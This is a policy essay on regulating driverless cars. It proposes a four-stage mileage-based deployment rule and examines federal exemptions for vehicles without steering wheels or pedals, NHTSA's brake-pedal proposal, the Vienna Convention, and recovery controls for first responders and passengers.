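Developers object, with some justification, that a fixed number of miles is arbitrary. California requires the same 50,000 miles for a shuttle on one suburban route as for a robotaxi covering Los Angeles. It requires exactly ten times as many for heavy vehicles, which suggests that regulators chose a round number. A developer with excellent simulation and a cautious plan must drive as far as one with neither, and the extra driving delays the benefits of self-driving cars.

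Some truck developers welcomed the rules anyway. Cannon quotes executives at Kodiak and PlusAI praising the rules for opening a path to commercial operation. Both companies wanted to enter a market that had been closed to them, so their praise doesn't show that they think 500,000 is the right minimum. Large companies may also mind a high minimum less than start-ups do, since it keeps competitors out for longer.

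Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, including the age at which a teenager can drive alone. Without a minimum distance, a company could leave each stage after a week of good luck, and officials would have only their own judgement to help them resist its pressure. The better answer to developers is to base the minimum on the risk the next stage creates. A small driverless fleet needs only enough evidence to rule out a very dangerous car, but a large fleet needs much more.

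### A sample four-stage rule

The rule below applies that idea to Level 4 passenger cars. Its numbers are based on Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers in five American cities, so regulators elsewhere should recalculate them from local crash rates. An injury crash is any crash with a reported injury, regardless of fault.

| Stage | Entry test | Limits | Reporting | What sends the car back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
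| 1. Safety driver | Closed-track tests and an independently reviewed safety case | Trained employee at the wheel, live camera monitoring, four hours' driving per shift | Monthly miles by road type, all crashes and every takeover | A serious-harm crash that software or poor supervision helped to cause: back to the track |
| 2. Driverless testing | 500,000 supervised miles with at most one injury crash, real or simulated | 100 cars, approved roads, no fares | As above, with near misses and stuck cars; serious crashes within 24 hours | A serious-harm crash that software helped to cause: back to stage 1 |
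| 3. Public fleet | 2.1 million driverless miles with at most three injury crashes | Approved roads and weather; fleet can at most double every six months | Monthly, with the data published | Eight injury crashes within 2 million miles: back to stage 2 |
| 4. Large fleets and private owners | 23 million driverless miles with at most one serious-harm crash | Car refuses to drive itself outside its operating limits or without safety updates | Quarterly, with the data published | Serious harm above the human rate over 50 million miles: back to stage 3, with owners supervising |

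The following conditions apply at every stage. A company that conceals a crash returns to stage 1 everywhere. A fault confined to one type of road returns the cars to an earlier stage only on that type of road. A new software version must pass tests based on a fixed set of earlier failures, then run on 5% of the fleet for 100,000 miles before the developer installs it on the rest. An urgent safety correction can skip the 100,000-mile trial if the developer tells the regulator first.

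The entry test for stage 2 is meant only to exclude bad cars. Human drivers would have about two injury crashes in 500,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous as human drivers would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing, but a car exactly as dangerous would pass 44% of the time. An independent engineer should rerun a sample of the simulated takeovers.

The test for stage 3 is much stricter. A car no better than human drivers would pass less than 5% of the time, and one five times as safe would pass 92%. A car only twice as safe would often fail at first, so the developer should be able to keep driving and apply again with a longer record. The regulator would then have to allow proportionately fewer crashes, because repeated attempts give a dangerous car more chances to pass by luck. The same applies to stage 4, where a limit of 12 serious-harm crashes in 93 million miles would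 be a reasonable alternative for a large fleet.

A start-up with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about eight months to reach stage 2. With 100 cars, each driving 140 miles a day (roughly the average for Waymo's cars), it would need another five months to complete the distance for stage 3. That schedule is considerably slower than California's minimum but faster than Waymo's progress in Phoenix.

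The limit of 100 cars matters most if the stage 2 test lets through a dangerous car. A car twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 11% chance of passing. Over 2.1 million miles, such cars would be in about 16 injury crashes if nobody stopped them sooner, compared with eight for human drivers. A fleet of 100 would take five months to drive that far, which would give the regulator time to act, while a fleet the size of Waymo's would take four days.

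## Removing the steering wheel and pedals

A regulator that finds a fault in a driverless fleet can put human drivers back in the cars if they still have steering wheels and pedals. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company could keep testing there with trained staff driving because its cars are production models that still have manual controls. A car without these controls can't go back to supervised driving, so if its software proves unsafe on some type of road, the regulator can only keep it off those roads or take it out of service.

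Removing the controls is therefore a separate decision from leaving the driver's seat empty. In the United States, each state decides whether a licensed person must be in the car, and the federal government decides what equipment a new car must have.

### Federal standards and exemptions

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

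The standards assume a human driver in two ways. Some require a driver control, such as the brake pedal in standard No. 135. Others set a test that depends on the controls, such as the steering test for electronic stability control in No. 126. NHTSA (2019) used these two standards as its main examples when it asked the public how to adapt the rules. However, Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* reports that, according to NHTSA, no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal.

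A company whose car has no brake pedal can wait for NHTSA to change the standard or apply for an exemption. Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure for commercial use:

1. The company shows that it meets one of four legal grounds. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, argued that the standards would stop it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complies.
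2. NHTSA publishes the application and asks for comments. Zoox's application drew 120.
3. NHTSA decides whether the company has met the legal ground, and whether the exemption would serve the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law.
4. If NHTSA grants the exemption, it can attach conditions. On Zoox's ground, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

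NHTSA's safety comparison is narrow. The agency checks, for example, whether the car stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. No federal standard covers how well the software drives. In its Zoox decision, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency wrote that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it considers an exemption.

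A federal exemption is therefore weak evidence that a car drives safely. A state that treated it as proof could let the public ride in cars whose driving no government had properly examined. NHTSA can still control how an exempt car operates by attaching conditions to the exemption.

### From Google's prototype to GM's Origin

In May 2014, Google unveiled a two-seat prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Google limited the car to 25 mph, which put it in a class of low-speed vehicles subject to few federal standards. California's test rules still required a driver who could take over, so Google fitted removable controls for testing there. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in one of the prototypes in Austin, Texas.

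Google also asked NHTSA how the standards for ordinary cars would apply to a car that no person could drive. In February 2016, the agency's chief counsel replied that, for the design Google had described, NHTSA would treat the self-driving system as the driver. The car still wasn't legal, because the brake standard required a foot control, which software couldn't operate. Google would need an exemption or a new standard. Google retired the prototype in 2017, and Waymo continued with production cars.

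Nuro, a delivery company, received the first exemption for an automated vehicle in February 2020. Its R2 carried groceries instead of people and couldn't exceed 25 mph. Because the R2 was a low-speed vehicle, Nuro needed exemptions only from the rules on mirrors, the windscreen and the reversing camera. NHTSA let Nuro deploy up to 5,000 R2s over two years. The case was easy because a slow vehicle with no occupants can go without a windscreen more safely than a car carrying passengers.

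In March 2022, NHTSA changed its occupant-protection standards to cover cars without manual controls. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* describes the proposal behind that rule, which applied the frontal crash protection requirements for front passengers to the traditional driver's position. The rule left the brake pedal requirement in place, though the changes were reported in some headlines as meaning that cars no longer needed steering wheels.

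General Motors applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without manual controls that it had developed with Cruise and Honda. NHTSA still hadn't decided when GM shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and cost. Cruise planned to use a new Chevrolet Bolt with a steering wheel instead. A regulator should be able to decide on an application in less than two years. Cruise had also lost its California driverless permits in October 2023, which was another problem for the Origin.

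### Zoox's two exemptions

Zoox's robotaxi has two rows of seats facing each other and a top speed of 75 mph. Zoox originally certified that the car met every federal standard. In its 2025 exemption request, the company maintained that it had done so in good faith, under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged NHTSA's position that they required certain hand and foot controls. NHTSA says it closed its investigation of the certification after exempting the cars on 4 August 2025 and requiring Zoox to remove or cover its statements of compliance.

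That first exemption allowed only demonstrations. NHTSA had long granted such exemptions for imported vehicles, including 347 automated ones between 2016 and 2024, and had recently opened them to American-built cars. In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) banned fares and restricted the cars to named areas. The cars could not run in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 mph.

The letter also required a trained remote assistant to be on duty, attentive and ready to make any car stop or pull over. Research on bored drivers is relevant here, since someone watching screens for hours may also miss a rare error. Zoox had to report any car that stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and couldn't continue without outside help.

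The commercial exemption followed on 30 July 2026. NHTSA (2026) made it effective from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and waived parts of eight standards. These include the standards on brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, but none of the eight is a steering standard.

| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Banned | Allowed, subject to state and local approval |
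| Number of cars | Only listed cars, with 50 at a time at first | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Duration | One year | Two years |
| Remote assistants | One on duty and ready to stop any car | Available at all times |
| Operating area | Named areas, on roads with limits up to 45 mph | NHTSA can change the operating terms, and Zoox must publish maps |

An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), gave the cap as 2,500 cars over two years. But NHTSA's own announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, allows 2,500 "annually for two years", or 5,000 in total.

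Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, lists other conditions. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and must report disengagements and traffic citations every month. NHTSA can order every car to stop operating if it finds an imminent safety risk. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) adds that remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox can't sell the cars to the public.

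Zoox had 105 cars at the time, so the cap would let its fleet grow about 24-fold in the first year. Under the sample staged rule, which would let the fleet at most double every six months, it would reach about 1,700 after two years. NHTSA can use its operating terms to keep growth below the cap. It has reason to watch closely, because in the same month as the approval, Zoox recalled all 105 cars to update their software because they might not detect heavy smoke.

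### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed changing brake standard No. 135 so that a car without manual controls could comply without an exemption. Cars with manual controls would still need a brake pedal. The table combines details from Mondaq with those Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist, gives in Automotive Testing Technology International.

| Requirement | Car with manual controls | Car without them, under the proposal |
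|---|---|---|
| Main brakes | Foot pedal | Onboard system |
| Parking brake | Hand or foot control | Onboard system |
| Stopping distance starts | When force reaches the pedal | When the system sends the braking command |
| Cold stop from 100 km/h | At most 70 metres | Same |
| Parking on a 20% slope | Must hold for five minutes | Same |
| Brake warning light | Visible to the driver | Visible from every seat |

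NHTSA would also drop, for all cars, the requirement that parking brakes work by friction, but the brakes would still have to hold mechanically if the power failed. The agency would forbid a design in which only someone outside the car could command the brakes.

In today's stopping test, engineers measure the force on the brake pedal. Without a pedal, they need an electronic signal equivalent to a driver's emergency stop, and the industry hasn't agreed on one. NHTSA would let each manufacturer specify the signal, but Shete points out that independent testers would then need access to the manufacturer's private signal codes.

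When brakes get hot and lose grip, an automated system can compensate by increasing the pressure. The proposal doesn't settle whether this correction should stay on during the test. Leaving it on would be more realistic, since that's how the car will drive. A second test with it off would show how much braking capacity is left.

Neither test would show whether the software brakes at the right time. With a one-second delay like the one Uber built into its test cars, a car at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres before the brakes act. The proposed measurement starts only when the system sends the braking command, so a car with that delay could still pass. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* acknowledges this limit and says the agency is developing separate standards for driving performance.

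NHTSA has proposed or planned changes to most of the standards that block cars without manual controls, and expects that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. But the cap on numbers and the other conditions that come with an exemption don't apply to cars that comply with the standards. If the equipment rules change before driving standards exist, a company could deploy any number of these cars without conditions like Zoox's. NHTSA could still investigate defects, and states could still refuse permits. It would be safer to keep a federal limit on numbers until the driving standards are ready, although that might require Congress to act.

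The proposal wasn't yet law when comments closed on 26 August 2026, a month later than NHTSA (2026) had first planned. The pedal requirement continues to apply until a final rule takes effect, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Tesla's Cybercab and the cap in Congress

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had begun producing it by July 2026 but hadn't explained how the car would satisfy the federal standards. Axios reported in August that the company hadn't sought an exemption and was unlikely to, because it expected the government to remove the rules obstructing the car.

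Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that the Zoox decision would help Tesla self-certify the Cybercab, because NHTSA had said on the record that software performance wasn't central to meeting the standards. That may remove one obstacle, but the missing brake pedal is another. Zoox tried certifying a car without one, and NHTSA rejected its reading of the rules. Unless NHTSA accepts a different reading from Tesla, the company needs a new brake standard or an exemption before it can put the Cybercab into commercial service. Federal law lets established carmakers test non-complying cars on public roads, so sightings of Cybercabs in Austin don't prove that the car complies.

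A higher cap would matter most to companies that want to build many such cars. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the cap in steps to 100,000 a year, but the Senate never passed it. According to press reports from early 2026, a draft of the current SELF DRIVE Act would have raised it to 90,000. Baker Donelson's summary of the Zoox decision describes the wider effort in Congress as apparently stalled.

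Raising the cap 36-fold, from 2,500 to 90,000, might be reasonable for a company with a long driverless record. But at a new company, a single software fault could affect tens of thousands of cars that nobody can drive by hand. A cap that rises with a company's safety record would suit both kinds of company better than one fixed cap.

### The Vienna Convention

Countries outside the United States may also have to consider the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Most European countries belong to it. An amendment in force since March 2016 accepts systems that meet UN vehicle regulations or that a driver can override or switch off. The amendment helped driver assistance but was still written for vehicles with a driver.

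A second amendment, Article 34 *bis*, took effect in July 2022. It treats the requirement for a driver as met while a car uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its use. This applies only within the country whose rules the car meets. A driverless car could therefore become illegal when it crosses a border, and if it had no manual controls, a person could not take over the driving.

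The amendment permits driverless cars but doesn't require any country to accept them. It also doesn't specify whether they need a steering wheel, which is left to vehicle regulations. The United States isn't a party to the Vienna Convention, but it is a party to the older Geneva Convention of 1949, which also requires a driver.

### Whether passengers need the controls

Google told NHTSA before the 2016 letter that passengers with access to the controls might override the software when it was driving correctly. NHTSA gives a similar reason for removing the pedal, which a passenger could press by accident or on purpose. Robotaxi passengers have no duty to stay ready and may never have learned to drive, so they are even less likely than distracted drivers to take over safely.

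Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told CNBC that if nobody will ever drive a car, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls". Removing them also frees space and lets seats face each other.

Passenger interference doesn't appear to be a pressing reason to remove the controls, because a company can disable them instead, as Tesla reportedly did with the steering wheels of its Austin robotaxis. Waymo also built up its driverless record with steering wheels in place, so its low crash rates already include any crashes that passengers caused by grabbing one.

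A steering wheel is of little use to an ordinary passenger. It would mainly help emergency crews and safety drivers.

### Moving a stalled car

In July 2026, Morrison told developers to deal immediately with what he called a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. In *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, DeMattia points out that this is in tension with Morrison's plan to drop manual controls. A steering wheel would help someone move a car that is blocking an ambulance.

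AAMVA (2026), the association of North American agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, raised the same problem in its comments to NHTSA. It asked NHTSA to keep manual brakes for passengers and first responders and, before changing the standard, to settle how passengers can stop the car. The association is right that crews need a dependable way to control the car, but a brake pedal can only stop it. A car blocking a fire station has usually stopped already, so the crew needs to release the brakes, steer and move it.

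The car can provide those functions without a conventional driver's seat. NHTSA's 2025 letter required Zoox's cars to be movable in automated or manual mode, with staff ready to travel to any car and take control. Zoox could drive a car remotely for short recovery tasks. A firefighter at the scene with a similar control would not have to wait for the company's staff.

The California DMV's 2026 rules require companies to train first responders, give them access to manual override systems, and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These rules should prevent some blockages, but a car that has lost its connection or has a fault may not respond to the order.

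The deadline for answering a call also doesn't guarantee that the car will move. Suppose a power cut stops 500 cars at once, and the company has 20 recovery workers who each need 15 minutes per car, including travel. Clearing them all would take more than six hours. Police could shorten that considerably if they could move the cars themselves.

A rule that allows cars without steering wheels should require a low-speed recovery control that works without a network connection or the main driving computer. It should be in the same place and work the same way on every make, since a fire crew can't learn a different device for each company. The control needs a lock to stop thieves and passengers from using it, and a speed limit of perhaps 5 mph. Crews should test it with gloves on, in the dark and on a car without main power before the regulator approves it.

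### Passengers who need to get out

A fault can also strand passengers in a stopped car. A steering wheel would help some of them, but not children, most blind passengers or someone too drunk to drive. They need doors they can open without power, a voice link to staff, and a way to request a stop.

The stop control is harder to design than a lift's emergency button, because stopping immediately on a motorway could kill the passenger. In Safe Autonomy (2022), Koopman asked whether an eight-year-old riding alone should be able to override a car's safety decisions. Requiring a qualified adult on every trip would avoid the problem but would exclude many of the people who would benefit most from driverless cars.

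AVSC, a consortium of automated vehicle developers, recommended in a 2020 best-practice document that passengers have a way to interrupt a trip if they think there is an emergency. NHTSA's brake proposal doesn't specify how that should work. A sensible default is for a stop button to request a stop at the nearest safe place and immediately connect the passenger to remote staff by voice. If smoke is filling the cabin, the staff may need to order a faster stop, so the voice link has to work even when the driving software has failed.

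### Keeping a way back to supervision

The strongest reason for caution is that without a steering wheel and pedals, officials could not respond to a fault by requiring safety drivers for a few months. They may hesitate to ground thousands of cars that people rely on, and so let the fault continue longer.

Zoox also tests its software in Toyota Highlanders with safety drivers, so engineers can try a correction in those cars first. But a Highlander differs from the robotaxi in shape, weight and steering system, so a correction that works in the Highlander may not work in the robotaxi.

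Google's removable controls were a better solution. A developer could build cars with fittings for a steering wheel and pedals, use the controls during supervised testing, and remove them once the model has a sufficient driverless record. The company could put them back if the cars had to return to supervised driving. This would add cost and be awkward in a vehicle whose seats all face inwards. For such vehicles, a regulator could instead require the company to keep a few otherwise identical cars with a driving position, so that safety drivers can test any correction before the rest of the fleet resumes service.
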